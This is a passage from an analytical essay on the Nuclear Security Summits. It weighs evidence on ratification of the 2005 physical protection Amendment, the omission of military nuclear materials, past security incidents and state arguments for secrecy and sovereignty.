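The defenders' best evidence concerns a binding agreement, the 2005 Amendment to the physical protection treaty. Kutchesfahani and colleagues credit the summits with a fivefold increase in its ratifications between 2009 and 2016, which finally brought it into force. If they are right, voluntary summits can support binding law rather than compete with it, because leaders who meet regularly can push each other to finish the legal work. All four summits urged countries to ratify. The Amendment secured enough ratifications to enter into force around the time of the last summit, which Nederlof, the Dutch ambassador, considered a "clear indication" of the summits' influence.

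Fivefold slightly overstates the increase in ratifications. The White House's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016) counts 78 ratifications since April 2009, the month of Obama's Prague speech. That implies 24 before it and 102 at the end, a little over four times as many. Eleven of the 78 came before the first summit opened, so the number nearly tripled from then on, from 35 to 102.

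Readers can check the timing against the IAEA's list of ratifications, which dates each one up to 15 September 2015. The last figure in the table follows from the date the 102nd country ratified.

| Period | New ratifications |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 5 |
| 2007 | 7 |
| 2008 | 9 |
| 2009 | 11 |
| 2010 | 12 |
| 2011 | 7 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013 | 10 |
| 2014 | 12 |
| 1 January to 15 September 2015 | 5 |
| 16 September 2015 to 8 April 2016 | 14 |

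The pace of ratification was already rising before the summits, and it did not jump after the first one. For five years it stayed at about the level of 2008 and 2009. At Seoul, leaders set a goal of bringing the Amendment into force by 2014, and they missed it by more than a year. This record seems to weaken the defenders' case, but the steady pace does not show that the summits had no effect. The keenest countries tend to ratify a treaty first, so the pace might well have fallen without any pressure.

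The last row is harder to explain without the summits. When Pakistan ratified on 24 March 2016, a week before leaders met in Washington, the IAEA (2016) announced that eight more ratifications were needed, and those eight arrived within fifteen days. Davenport reports that Azerbaijan and New Zealand, which also attended the summit, had ratified in the same few weeks. Pakistan is the most striking case because Cann and colleagues had just identified it as the only participant to have taken no action on either the Amendment or the nuclear terrorism convention.

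Summit participants were also more likely than other countries to ratify the Amendment. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that 18 of the 53 participants had ratified before April 2010 and another 30 had done so by mid-2018. Their share rose from about a third to about nine tenths. Countries outside the summits supplied more of the new ratifications, 52, including the deciding one from Nicaragua. But there were far more of these countries, and only about two thirds of them had joined by 2018. American diplomats were also offering them help with ratification, so some may have been responding to the same campaign. All this is decent evidence that the summits sped up ratification, but weaker evidence that the Amendment would have stalled without them.

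Malin and Roth agree that the summits helped build support for the Amendment, but reply that governments were ratifying a set of general principles with no specific standards.

### Was a stronger treaty available?

To show that pledges achieved more than a treaty would have, defenders need to show that governments would have refused a stronger treaty. The best evidence predates the summits. In November 1999 the IAEA convened government experts to discuss whether the 1980 treaty needed revising. After 18 months they could not reach consensus that it did, according to DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, although all agreed that physical protection needed strengthening. They settled on recommending that others draft a "well defined amendment", and listed five subjects it should "clearly exclude". Those subjects, which appear in the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials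 and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001), are nearly the same ones that critics later demanded a treaty cover.

| What the experts wanted to exclude in 2001 | What the 2005 Amendment requires | What participants did voluntarily during the summits |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to other countries on implementation | Only information about relevant laws | At least 49 progress reports at each of the last three summits |
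| Peer review | Nothing | More than two dozen states requested or received IPPAS missions |
| Mandatory use of INFCIRC/225 | Nothing | 38 states pledged to meet its intent |
| Mandatory international oversight | Nothing | Nothing |
| Military material and facilities | Nothing | A sentence in each communiqué |

The defenders' argument rests mainly on the first three rows. Governments had refused to put reporting, peer review and the IAEA's recommendations into a treaty, but within fifteen years many of them accepted all three voluntarily. The voluntary versions were weaker, for the reasons Herbach and others gave, but the realistic alternative in each case was what the middle column shows.

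The experts drew up their list in May 2001, before the attacks of 11 September, but the attacks changed little about what governments would accept. That December, 43 delegations met to draft the amendment and failed to produce a text, according to Wagner's *IAEA Physical Protection Meeting Stalls*. One person familiar with the talks told Wagner that Belgium and, to a lesser degree, France and Britain were reluctant, but a European official denied this. George Bunn, a former American negotiator, suspected that the Europeans feared the cost of unnecessarily strict measures, and that Russia and China had been content to hide behind their reluctance. The drafting group finished in March 2003 with issues still outstanding. Austria and 24 other countries then circulated a proposal, and 88 states adopted the final text by consensus in July 2005, according to the IAEA's record of the negotiations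 (2006). The final text kept all five exclusions, apart from the mild duty to share laws, which was already in the 1980 treaty.

The Amendment took sixteen and a half years from the experts' first meeting to entry into force. If leaders had opened negotiations on a new treaty at the first summit and moved at the same speed, they would have had a text at the end of 2015 and a treaty in force in the autumn of 2026. *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* (Reif and Horner, 2016) quotes an email from a senior White House official, who said there was "not adequate support" for legally binding standards, given the decade-long wait for the Amendment and the small share of IAEA members that had joined the 2014 initiative.

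However, the wait for ratifications is weaker evidence than the official made it sound, because much of the delay was due to the rule for entry into force. The Amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the treaty's parties, a number that rose as more countries joined, while Brill and Bernhard's draft convention needed only 22 ratifications. By the IAEA's list, the Amendment had 22 by 24 December 2008, less than three and a half years after its adoption, including those of India and Russia. With the lower threshold, it would have been in force, at least for those countries, before Obama's Prague speech.

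The United States also caused some of the delay, as Reif (2015) describes in *Obama Signs Nuclear Security Legislation*. The Senate approved the Amendment overwhelmingly in September 2008, but Congress also had to update the criminal code. Obama sent Congress a draft in March 2010 and promised at the summit a month later to speed up ratification. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2012 and 2013, but they stalled in the Senate, largely because Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley disagreed over whether prosecutors should be able to seek the death penalty for nuclear terrorism and use wiretaps to investigate it. Congress passed the measure only in June 2015, after a House committee had attached it to a surveillance bill. The United States completed ratification on 31 July, and the White House's *U.S. Ratification of Nuclear Security Treaties* (2016) presented this as fulfilling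 the 2010 pledge.

Both sides can use this episode. For defenders of pledges, it shows how long even a modest and popular treaty can take in the country leading the effort. Cann and colleagues say that scepticism about treaties in Washington was one reason Obama's administration turned to voluntary pledges. For critics, the Americans were citing a delay they had helped to cause. Miles Pomper of the Fissile Materials Working Group said in the Council for Livable World's *Congress Passes Critical Anti-Nuclear Terror Legislation with Today's Surveillance Reform Bill* (2015) that other countries had had "a ready excuse for inaction". The episode also weakens the case for pledges, because a president made one at his own summit, with the treaty already approved, and needed more than five years to keep it. But the senators' quarrel was not about how to guard nuclear material, so it is little evidence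 of whether governments would have accepted stricter rules.

Russia ratified the binding Amendment, which left nearly everything to governments' discretion, in 2008, and Pakistan did so in 2016. Neither would sign the non-binding 2014 initiative, which included a promise of periodic peer reviews. For these two governments at least, legal obligation was apparently less of an obstacle than outside review. This suggests that the defenders are right that a strong treaty with worldwide membership was probably not achievable between 2010 and 2016. Their case is weaker if they mean that no new treaty was achievable.

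Leaders never used the pressure of a summit to negotiate even a smaller treaty among willing states, although they used it to extract ratifications in March 2016. They could have negotiated one without giving up the pledges, since advocates of a convention wrote in Gulf News that it would supplement voluntary agreements. Trevor Findlay, a nuclear governance specialist at Harvard, thought the last summit's plan for the IAEA could at least have proposed that the agency's voluntary recommendations eventually become binding.

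## The case that leaving out military materials left most of the danger untouched

The summit pledges and the 2005 Amendment dealt almost entirely with civilian material. When President Obama opened the last summit, he told the other leaders that hundreds of military as well as civilian facilities still held roughly 2,000 tons of nuclear material, and that "not all of this is properly secured" (White House, *Remarks With Prime Minister Mark Rutte of the Netherlands*, 2016).

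Five months earlier, an NTI study group had argued that governments could not solve this problem if they ignored the military part of the stock. Its co-chairs were Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, and Richard Lugar and Sam Nunn, the former senators who gave their names to the American programme for securing Soviet weapons. The members included people who knew from experience how armed forces look after warheads, among them retired generals who had commanded American and French nuclear forces and a former head of the Russian defence ministry directorate that guards nuclear weapons. Members took part in a personal capacity and did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

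NTI's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* (2015) argues that terrorists who want a bomb will look for the least protected source of HEU, whether a government calls it civilian or military. Yet the detailed rules covered only civilian material, about 17 per cent of the total. Governments had no agreed standard for the other 83 per cent and no multilateral way to reassure each other about its security. The co-chairs concluded that the world still had no effective global system, and NTI added that the gap weakened the credibility of efforts to protect civilian material. *Strengthening the Security of Military Nuclear Materials* (Pitts-Kiefer, Ratz and Bieniawski, 2015) quotes former defence officials who asked why anyone would accept a security system for only "a small fraction" of the material that could destroy a city.

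The point about thieves can also support the opposite conclusion. If warhead depots are much harder to rob than research reactors, terrorists will go to the reactors, and the summits were right to concentrate on them. Tonnage doesn't settle the matter either, because a bomb needs so little material. Fitzpatrick, Sokova and colleagues (2016) note in *Improving the security of all nuclear materials*, a study for the Swiss government, that the IAEA recommends its strictest protection for anything over 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of HEU. The civilian 17 per cent came to more than 300 tonnes. The rules left out 83 per cent of the material, but how much of the danger they left out depends on how well governments guard that material.

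### Five kinds of military material

NTI classes all HEU and separated plutonium outside civilian programmes as military, and divides this material into five types. The table shows each type's share of the world's weapons-usable material, using figures from Fitzpatrick and colleagues, and who looks after it in the United States, according to NTI.

| Type of military material | Share of world stock | Who holds it in the United States |
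|---|---|---|
| In active warheads | 13% | Armed forces, or the Department of Energy during transport and maintenance |
| In retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 8% | Armed forces or the Department of Energy |
| In naval reactors and naval fuel reserves | 13% | The Navy on its ships, civilian contractors for the reserves |
| Declared excess to military needs | 9% | Civilian contractors at Department of Energy sites |
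| Other non-civilian uses, including bulk storage | 37% | Civilian contractors at Department of Energy sites |

The shares add up to 80 per cent, not 83, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues don't explain the difference. Active warheads, which most people probably picture when they hear of military nuclear material, contain a fairly small part of it. The types in the last two rows make up 46 per cent of the world's stock and more than half of all military material. In the United States, civilians run the sites that hold these materials. Civilian guards also protect the Pantex Plant in Texas, where retired warheads await dismantlement. Other countries may divide the work differently.

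Some sites handle both military and civilian material. A company in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy and for six civilian research reactors. The Y-12 complex, also in Tennessee, makes warhead components and supplies HEU for research reactors and medical isotopes. Russia's Mayak complex has made weapon parts and reprocesses fuel from naval reactors, research reactors and power stations. Pakistan's reprocessing plant for military plutonium at Chashma shares a site with a civilian power station.

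Fitzpatrick and colleagues worry that staff at some facilities may be confused about which level of protection applies. They add that the risk is usually highest when material is moving, and that material leaving a weapons programme can pass through several facilities with different security rules. They favour the US National Academies' 1994 proposal to guard surplus plutonium throughout disposal almost as strictly as an intact weapon.

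These mixed sites support NTI's case, because a government that follows the IAEA's guidance for civilian HEU can hardly call that guidance unworkable for military HEU at the same site.

### How much material the rules left out

NTI's figure of 83 per cent is based on estimates for the end of 2014 by Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst in Geneva. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, published newer figures in June 2026 in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*.

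| Tonnes | End of 2014 (NTI) | Start of 2025 (IPFM) |
|---|---|---|
| All HEU | 1,366 | 1,240 |
| All separated plutonium | 507 | 570 |
| Total | 1,873 | 1,810 |
| What the next rows count | Material outside civilian programmes | Material in weapons or available for them |
| HEU in that category | 1,330 | 1,100 |
| Plutonium in that category | 226 | 140 |
| Total in that category | 1,556 | 1,240 |
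| Share of all material | 83% | 69% |

The two columns count different things, which is why the military share appears to fall by 14 points in ten years. NTI counts everything outside civilian programmes as military. IPFM counts only what governments have in weapons or could put there, so it leaves out naval fuel reserves and any material that a government has promised not to use in weapons. Material covered by such a promise may be physically unchanged. The United States has declared 49.4 tonnes of plutonium excess to military needs, and most of it is still in weapon components.

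The country figures in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, allow a rough conversion from IPFM's category to NTI's. The conversion adds back about 107 tonnes of HEU: 84.7 tonnes in the American naval reserve, 16.1 tonnes that the United States plans to dilute, and some 6 tonnes that India has made for submarine fuel. It also adds the 49.4 tonnes of American plutonium and 40 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium covered by pledges or agreements. The total is then about 1,436 tonnes, or 79 per cent of the world's stock.

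By this count, military plutonium comes to 229 tonnes, almost the same as NTI's 226 tonnes for 2014. Part of the remaining gap between 79 and 83 per cent comes from growth of about 60 tonnes in civilian plutonium, which lowers the military share without making any military material safer. The rest is within the margin of error, since the estimate for Russian HEU alone is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way.

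At the end of 2014, about 97 per cent of HEU was outside civilian programmes, compared with only 45 per cent of plutonium. Removing civilian HEU was among the summits' main achievements, but the civilian stock by then was only 36 tonnes. Defenders of the summits can reply that those 36 tonnes included some of the most exposed material in the world, at universities and research centres that no army protected.

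Only a small part of the world's HEU and plutonium is under international safeguards or other monitoring. Kristensen and Korda put the amount at 10 tonnes of HEU and 160 tonnes of plutonium, a little over 9 per cent of the combined total and less than 1 per cent of the HEU. Even civilian material is often outside safeguards. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists about 379 tonnes of plutonium that governments declared as civilian. Only about 146 tonnes of this were under safeguards by the IAEA or Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency. Most of the rest was British or Russian.

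Safeguards are not a security measure, though. Inspectors count and measure material to check that a government has not diverted it to weapons, but they don't test the fences, guards or alarms. Accurate records may reveal a theft, but only after it has happened.

Nuclear material can be under safeguards and still be poorly guarded. South Africa's HEU, left over from a former weapons programme, is under safeguards, like all HEU in countries without nuclear weapons. In November 2007, four armed men broke into the Pelindaba research centre, which stores it. According to Fitzpatrick and colleagues, the intruders got past an electrified fence, disabled alarms, cut the site's communications and shot someone in the emergency control centre. They did not reach the HEU, and their motive is still unclear. A well-guarded warhead that no inspector has seen may be safer than that HEU was, so we can infer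 little from the figure of 9 per cent about how much of the world's material is poorly guarded.

### What the security incidents prove

NTI's *Military Materials Security Study Group*, a project summary, disputes the common assumption that military material is better protected than civilian material. Governments publish little about how they guard military material, so the evidence is mostly incidents that became public.

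In 2007, personnel at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The aircraft stood unguarded overnight, flew 1,500 miles to a base in Louisiana, and stood unguarded there until a maintenance crew noticed the warheads. One of the world's best-funded armed forces had lost track of six nuclear weapons for 36 hours. If someone had stolen one, nobody would have known to look for it. But the missiles were on air force bases or in the air the whole time, and terrorists could not have planned a theft around a mistake that nobody expected.

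The break-in at Y-12 in July 2012 is more worrying, because the intruders were outsiders and chose their target. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through four fences at the site where the United States stores most of its military HEU. They spray-painted walls and hammered at concrete while guards ignored the alarms, and some cameras were faulty. NTI says they spent nearly an hour and a half inside before a guard noticed them, while Fitzpatrick and colleagues say around two hours. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms".

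The activists showed that detection and response could both fail at a site that people had compared to Fort Knox for its security. They never entered the storage building, so they did not show that they could steal HEU, and thieves would also have had to find the material and escape with it. The case is evidence against assuming that material is safe because its purpose is military, but it is not evidence about how well soldiers guard such material, because a civilian contractor ran the site.

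A British case from 2013 is much weaker evidence. Up to 50 Ministry of Defence law enforcement staff were investigated for allegedly sleeping on duty and skipping patrols at a warhead plant in Berkshire. NTI places the case at Burghfield, while Fitzpatrick and colleagues place it at nearby Aldermaston. Even if every allegation was true, the failure of one layer of protection doesn't mean an intruder could have reached a warhead. In the same year, American missile launch officers fell asleep with the blast door to their control capsule open.

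NTI's 2015 report cites Y-12, the sleeping launch officers and Burghfield as its three examples of security breaches. It acknowledges that none of them put nuclear material at risk of theft, and uses them to make a narrower point about weak security culture and staff who don't follow procedures.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues add cases from other countries. Peace activists entered Belgium's Kleine Brogel airbase in February 2010 and reached the shelters believed to hold American nuclear bombs. Activists got in again later that year, and others entered the Dutch airbase at Volkel in 2014. None is known to have opened a shelter. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the government cut power to Incirlik airbase, which held an estimated 50 American bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. Nobody tried to take the bombs, but guards and fences offer less protection if part of the host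 country's military rebels.

Between 2007 and 2012, militants in Pakistan attacked several bases and a munitions factory believed to have links to the nuclear programme. In the last attack, eight men in Pakistani military uniforms carried rocket-propelled grenades and explosive vests. The attackers never reached the interior of the bases, and nuclear weapons seem to have been incidental to their aims. In Russia, the general in charge of guarding nuclear weapons said in 2001 that terrorist groups had twice carried out surveillance of storage sites. This supports NTI's premise that terrorists would not rule out a military target, although the Russian security services apparently stopped the groups early.

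Thefts of Russian naval fuel are the clearest evidence that military custody can fail. In 1993, thieves took two fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 36 per cent, from a naval base in the Murmansk region. In another case, thieves took 4.5 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium from the Sevmorput shipyard, and staff noticed only because someone had left the storage area door open. Most of the culprits were officers or contractors working with the Northern Fleet. Together, the two hauls contained about 1.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 6 per cent of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA considers potentially enough for a bomb. In 1998, Russian security services stopped a plot involving 18.5 kilograms of HEU in the Chelyabinsk region, which contains Mayak and several other weapons sites.

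These cases date from the troubled years after the Soviet collapse, and foreign governments later helped Russia to improve protection. It is unclear how much went missing before then. Police seized small samples of HEU in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011, apparently from the same source. Some reports allege it was Mayak. The samples may have been meant for potential buyers of a larger quantity, which nobody has found.

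The thefts and break-ins refute the claim that military sites are secure simply because they are military. They don't show whether such sites are better or worse guarded than civilian ones, because nobody has compared the number of incidents with the number of sites of each kind. America and Britain appear so often in these lists partly because their governments and newspapers publish more, and a country with no known incidents may just be better at hiding them.

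It is even less certain that an international standard would have prevented the failures. Y-12 already had fences, cameras and alarms, and would probably have met most of the IAEA's recommendations on paper. Its security failed because contractors did not repair equipment and guards did not respond. NTI's recommendations partly address this through independent oversight and exercises in which mock attackers try to defeat a site's defences. These measures would do more to stop guards sleeping on duty than a rule about the number of fences would.

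### The proposed gift basket and what leaders adopted

NTI wanted countries with military materials to sign a joint pledge, known as a gift basket, at the 2016 summit. Signatories would reaffirm their duty under Resolution 1540 to account for and protect all nuclear material, and commit to securing their military material at least to the standards of the IAEA's INFCIRC/225/Rev.5. Each country would also describe steps of its own choosing, such as training exercises, new regulations or exchanges of good practice with other countries.

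This would have required very little of the signatories. The duty in the first part was already binding, and each government could write the third part as it liked. The second part was new as a joint pledge, but Russia already claimed to meet that standard, and nobody would have checked whether countries kept the pledge. No signatory would have had to admit inspectors or reveal how much material it held.

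The pledge failed anyway, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported after the summit that "several countries were unwilling to sign even this modest statement", without naming them. It described a statement on the importance of securing military materials, with a list of national steps, and did not mention the commitment to IAEA standards, so the version that governments rejected may have been even weaker than the one published in 2015.

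Even if every nuclear-armed participant had signed, most of the material would still have been left out, because Russia did not attend. According to Kristensen and Korda's figures for 2025, Russia has about 61 per cent of all material in or available for weapons, the United States has about 32 per cent, and the other nuclear-armed countries share the remaining 7 per cent. In terms of weight, American conduct therefore mattered far more than the other participants' missing signatures.

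The United States did make some disclosures. One of the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Fact Sheets* (2016) covers the security of American military material and lists physical protection, staff reliability checks, training, performance assessment and safety features in the weapons. Obama told the summit that the aim was to help other nations improve their security and transparency. Another fact sheet gives the national HEU inventory, which fell from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 tonnes in September 2013. The government had not released such data for fifteen years.

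The White House's *United States National Progress Report* (2016) adds that the government had updated the UN on the security of its military material eight days before the summit opened, through the reporting process for Resolution 1540. It had also held an exchange with Britain and France in 2014 that included a peer review of Y-12's vulnerability assessment. This was an outside review at a weapons site, but only two close allies took part and the public did not learn what they found. The inventory gave other countries an official figure for how much HEU the United States had, but no evidence of how well it was guarded.

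The UK Government's *National Statement* (2016) devoted one paragraph to military nuclear materials. It said Britain's arrangements rested on "no unauthorised access", several layers of security, staff vetting and strict accounting based on British law and industry practice. It did not commit Britain to the IAEA's recommendations for this material or mention any foreign review. Pakistan said it had secured nuclear materials and "all related facilities" in "all places", which NTI thought could include military ones. The American and British statements came close to the third part of the pledge NTI had wanted, but participants did not jointly commit to the standard in the second part.

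The final communiqué added nothing to the earlier ones on military materials, and the five Action Plans, meant to continue the summits' work, did not address them. NTI thought the plan for the UN would have been a natural place for nuclear-armed countries to promise to include information about these materials in their Resolution 1540 reports. Leaders also did not choose a forum for further talks on the subject, and there were no more summits to come.

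## The case for leaving military materials to each state

Governments with nuclear weapons rarely explain in public why other countries should have no say in how they guard their military material. Most of the officials and experts whom Fitzpatrick and colleagues interviewed on the subject spoke anonymously. The arguments for excluding this material therefore come mainly from people who organised the summits or studied them, some of whom also wanted nuclear-armed states to do more.

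### Starting with the weakest sites

One argument is that the summits concentrated on civilian material because it was the most vulnerable. Mishra (2016), in *Nuclear Security Summits*, describes a general perception that civilian HEU is the material most open to misuse and smuggling, while military assets are "relatively better guarded". But he also lists the lack of any mechanism for military materials among the problems the summits left behind. Mishra teaches international studies in Gujarat and doesn't speak for the Indian government.

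Holgate (2026), in *Keeping the World Safe from Nuclear Terrorism*, makes the narrower claim that stealing a finished weapon from any of the nine nuclear-armed countries would be "extremely difficult". In the same sentence she warns about hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in weapons and civilian programmes. Her confidence applies to warheads, which contain only about a fifth of the world's weapons-usable material.

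The American government claimed more in its report to the 2014 summit, writing that it secured all its military material "in exemplary fashion" (quoted in NTI's *Building International Confidence in the Security of Military Materials*, 2014). This was less than two years after the break-in at Y-12. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had such assurances in mind when they argued that the world should not simply accept the "solemn word" of the authorities. But the American government had also published its regulations and security budgets for military material, which outsiders could examine.

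Because summit time was limited, it made sense to start with poorly guarded research reactors, but that doesn't explain as well why leaders had still not reached military material by the fourth summit. When Suzuki (2018), in *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*, asked Holgate about the most imminent threats, she named Russia, India and Pakistan. She worried about Russia because of its huge stocks, corruption and shrinking security budgets, and about India and Pakistan because they were making more material and revealing little about how they guarded it. All three have nuclear weapons, and much of their material is military.

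### Secrets that could help a thief or an enemy

A description of a site's guards, alarms and weak points would help anyone planning to rob it. Knowing where a stock is kept could also help an enemy bomb it, which matters most to a country with a small arsenal that relies on concealment. According to NTI, concern for classified information has made states reluctant to share anything about military materials.

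Holgate's account of the Soviet Union suggests a limit to this argument. She told Suzuki that Soviet security rested on hiding things, including whole cities, from NATO and from the Soviet population. This made sense when the threat came from outside. Once Russian society began to open up, the government could no longer keep such secrets and needed several layers of defence and checks on its own staff. Secrecy also does little to protect material from employees, who already know where it is, as the thefts of Russian naval fuel showed.

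NTI replies that governments apply secrecy too widely. A warhead component is more sensitive than a drum of surplus uranium, so governments could start with the less sensitive material. For the more sensitive material, NTI suggested ways to reassure other countries without showing them everything.

The least intrusive measure is an aggregate declaration, in which a government publishes how much material it has in each category. In 2012 the United States published a history of its plutonium stock from 1944 to 2009, including the quantities at individual weapons sites. Such a declaration gives other governments some confidence that a state keeps proper accounts.

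Under managed access, foreign reviewers visit a site, but the host controls what they see, for example by covering equipment or closing off some rooms. Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out that a review need not include a visit to a secret facility. Experts could compare how two countries vet their staff, or how they get guards to take alarms seriously. The failures at Y-12 largely involved people and maintenance, so such a review could be useful even if the reviewers saw no warheads.

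Where a state can't admit foreigners, NTI proposes a "trusted agent", someone from the host country or a close ally whose scientific reputation and security training would lend weight to their assessment of the site. It would be difficult to find a person whom both sides trust. Pakistan's armed forces, for example, would be unlikely to choose an examiner who satisfied India.

Exchanges between a few governments can be more detailed, as when the Americans, British and French reviewed Y-12's vulnerability assessment in 2014. NTI notes that the United States already had arrangements with each of the other two to protect shared sensitive information. The three governments were still consulting on nuclear threat reduction a decade later, according to the White House's *Joint Statement of the P3* (2024), though those talks need not involve military sites. NTI wanted exchanges like the Y-12 review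 to eventually include more countries, even some without military materials.

Each of these options limits either what is disclosed or who learns it. Any country can read a declaration, but it reveals little about security. Allies can share a lot with each other, but they were probably not very worried to begin with. Many of NTI's precedents are also American, including the "Media Day" when reporters used to tour the Pantex warhead plant. Holgate told Suzuki that openness was "very easy for the United States", because Congress controls the money and questions officials in public. For most other nuclear-armed states, openness would be voluntary.

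### What Russia and the United States opened to each other

The best evidence on secrecy comes from the United States and Russia, which had spent forty years preparing for war with each other. From the 1990s, American teams worked at Russian military sites, and some arrangements also gave Russians access to American sites. The table's sources are NTI's 2014 paper and, for the last row, Fitzpatrick and colleagues.

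| Arrangement | What the host opened | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Russian warhead storage sites | Securing and dismantling weapons |
| Material Protection, Control and Accounting | Russian sites that stored HEU and plutonium | Improving security |
| Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement | Closed reactors in both countries and some stored plutonium | Checking that the reactors stayed shut |
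| HEU Purchase Agreement | Sensitive Russian plants, including Mayak and Seversk | Checking that the HEU came from dismantled warheads |
| US–UK–Russian exchanges, 2008–2013 | American and Russian sites, including Y-12 | Sharing security practices |

The HEU Purchase Agreement shows how a country can partly open a site. Russia was selling the United States reactor fuel made from warhead uranium, and the Americans wanted to confirm that the uranium came from warheads. Workers at Mayak cut the weapon components into shavings and converted them to uranium oxide, and other plants then diluted the uranium until it was no longer usable in a bomb. American experts visited the Russian plants, counted containers of weapons-grade HEU and took radiation measurements to determine how enriched it was. They made more than 40,000 measurements over twenty years, and NTI says that none disclosed sensitive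 information. Cutting up the components probably helped protect that information, because shavings don't have the shape of a weapon part.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to go further in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed a method that would let inspectors verify plutonium or HEU still in classified form without learning its secret details. When the IAEA's board discussed the project in June 1999, nobody seriously challenged the agency's involvement. Fitzpatrick and colleagues believe the same tools could in principle work for surplus military material in any country.

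This record shows that governments can open military sites without giving away their secrets, but it offers less evidence on how to judge whether a site is secure. The 40,000 measurements showed how enriched the uranium was, but did not assess how well it was guarded. NTI's list also includes no warhead assembly plants. The programmes that did deal with security involved unusually close contact, and participants in a Stanley Center discussion of cooperation with Russia and China concluded that trust and personal relationships between the experts were "indispensable".

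The circumstances were also unusual. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Russia needed help that the United States was willing to pay for. A government that feels strong, or whose only visitors would come from a rival, has less reason to accept such an arrangement.

Cooperation also depended on good relations. In February 2013, American, British and Russian officials held their seventh annual workshop on nuclear security (NNSA, *US, UK, Russian Federation Hold Trilateral Nuclear Security Best Practices Workshop*, 2013). The exchanges stopped that year. Long-standing cooperation between Washington and Moscow on nuclear security officially ended in December 2014 (Loukianova, *Improving Nuclear Security*, 2015). Fitzpatrick and colleagues blame worsening relations for the end of both the exchanges and the Trilateral Initiative, and don't mention any leak of secrets.

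### Sovereignty and the risk of an empty chair

Another argument is that guarding weapons is the duty of the state that owns them and no other country can take it over. Even critics of the exclusion accept this. NTI calls nuclear security "a sovereign responsibility, especially when it comes to military materials". But it agrees with Holgate that other governments have a legitimate interest in how well a state guards its materials. They can ask for evidence of good security without asking to control it.

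Officials from several countries told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that the IAEA in particular should keep to civilian material. The agency's statute forbids it to "further any military purpose", but the researchers argue that preventing theft does not serve a military purpose. They also note that the agency dealt with material from former weapons programmes in Iraq and South Africa. They concede that the real obstacle is political, because the IAEA owes much of its success to its reputation as a technical body.

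Holgate, too, doubts that an organisation with worldwide membership is the right place for this work. Her essay in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues notes that fewer than ten countries have military material, and that the other countries have never managed to say precisely what they expect from those that do. She would start with a smaller meeting of the United States, Britain and France, then bring in China and Russia, and eventually every country with nuclear weapons. But she also writes that countries with weapons programmes "can and should do more" to inform the rest.

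The most serious argument for leaving military material out of the summits is that nuclear-armed states would have stayed away from a meeting that examined their arsenals. If so, including it would have prevented much of the progress on civilian material. The evidence for this is indirect. Even the communiqués' one sentence on weapons material was hard to negotiate. In 2014 the Dutch hosts wanted more attention for the subject but got no concrete result. In 2016 several countries refused to sign even a modest joint statement.

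But the countries that refused to sign in 2016 did not boycott the summit over the request. Russia stayed away, saying it doubted the "added value" of the meeting, but Loukianova thinks the crisis over Ukraine is the likelier explanation. Nuclear-armed governments could evidently turn down a request about military material and still attend. They might have reacted differently to a demand for outside inspection, which nobody made a condition of attendance.

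### Keeping out the dispute over disarmament

The organisers also avoided the subject to keep the summit out of the dispute over nuclear disarmament. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five countries may keep nuclear weapons for now but must pursue disarmament, and many of the other parties think they have made far too little progress. Holgate told Suzuki that the organisers tried to keep the summit "protected from that disarmament debate", which already had forums in Geneva and New York. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) reports that Gary Samore, who worked on the summits for Obama, and other American policymakers also worried that a larger meeting would bring in spoilers and side issues.

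When every government has to approve a text, a sentence about guarding warheads can easily lead to a negotiation about getting rid of them. For example, a ministerial declaration on nuclear security published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs affirms that states are responsible for securing material "used for military purposes", and its next paragraph recalls that progress on disarmament is urgently needed.

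The dispute entered the summits anyway. By 2014 it was becoming clear that the United States and Russia would not soon agree on further cuts, and a group of frustrated countries issued a joint statement in The Hague. Sixteen governments, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, returned to the theme in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016). They wrote that nuclear security could not improve if leaders dealt only with the "relatively small quantity" of material in peaceful use. They demanded that nuclear-armed states secure, reduce and irreversibly eliminate their arsenals and stocks of weapon-grade material.

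The sixteen made their statement as a gift basket, so the United States did not have to agree with it, and the summits' other work continued. A joint pledge on military materials could have used the same format, so the risk to consensus is a weak reason for not having one. Leaving military stocks out also gave the sixteen a grievance. Holgate recalled that South Africa's president told one of the summits, in effect, that his country would keep its HEU until all the world's HEU was under safeguards. She also thought he did not take nuclear terrorism seriously, so the demand may have been partly an excuse, but the exclusion of military stocks made that excuse easy to offer.

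Some supporters of disarmament had a more basic objection to the summits' approach. Brazil's national statement in 2016 quoted the UN secretary-general's remark that "there are no right hands for these wrong weapons". *Strange Spectacle* (2016), a commentary distributed by the news agency IPS, argued that there were "no safe hands, state or non-state". If this is right, a campaign to keep bombs from terrorists may encourage people to accept the same bombs when a government guards them well. Neither text says that better security would make arsenals look legitimate, and the sixteen governments explicitly wanted the stocks secured. But the worry follows from their position, and it applies to NTI's proposals as much as to the summits, because a standard for protecting warheads presupposes that states will keep them.

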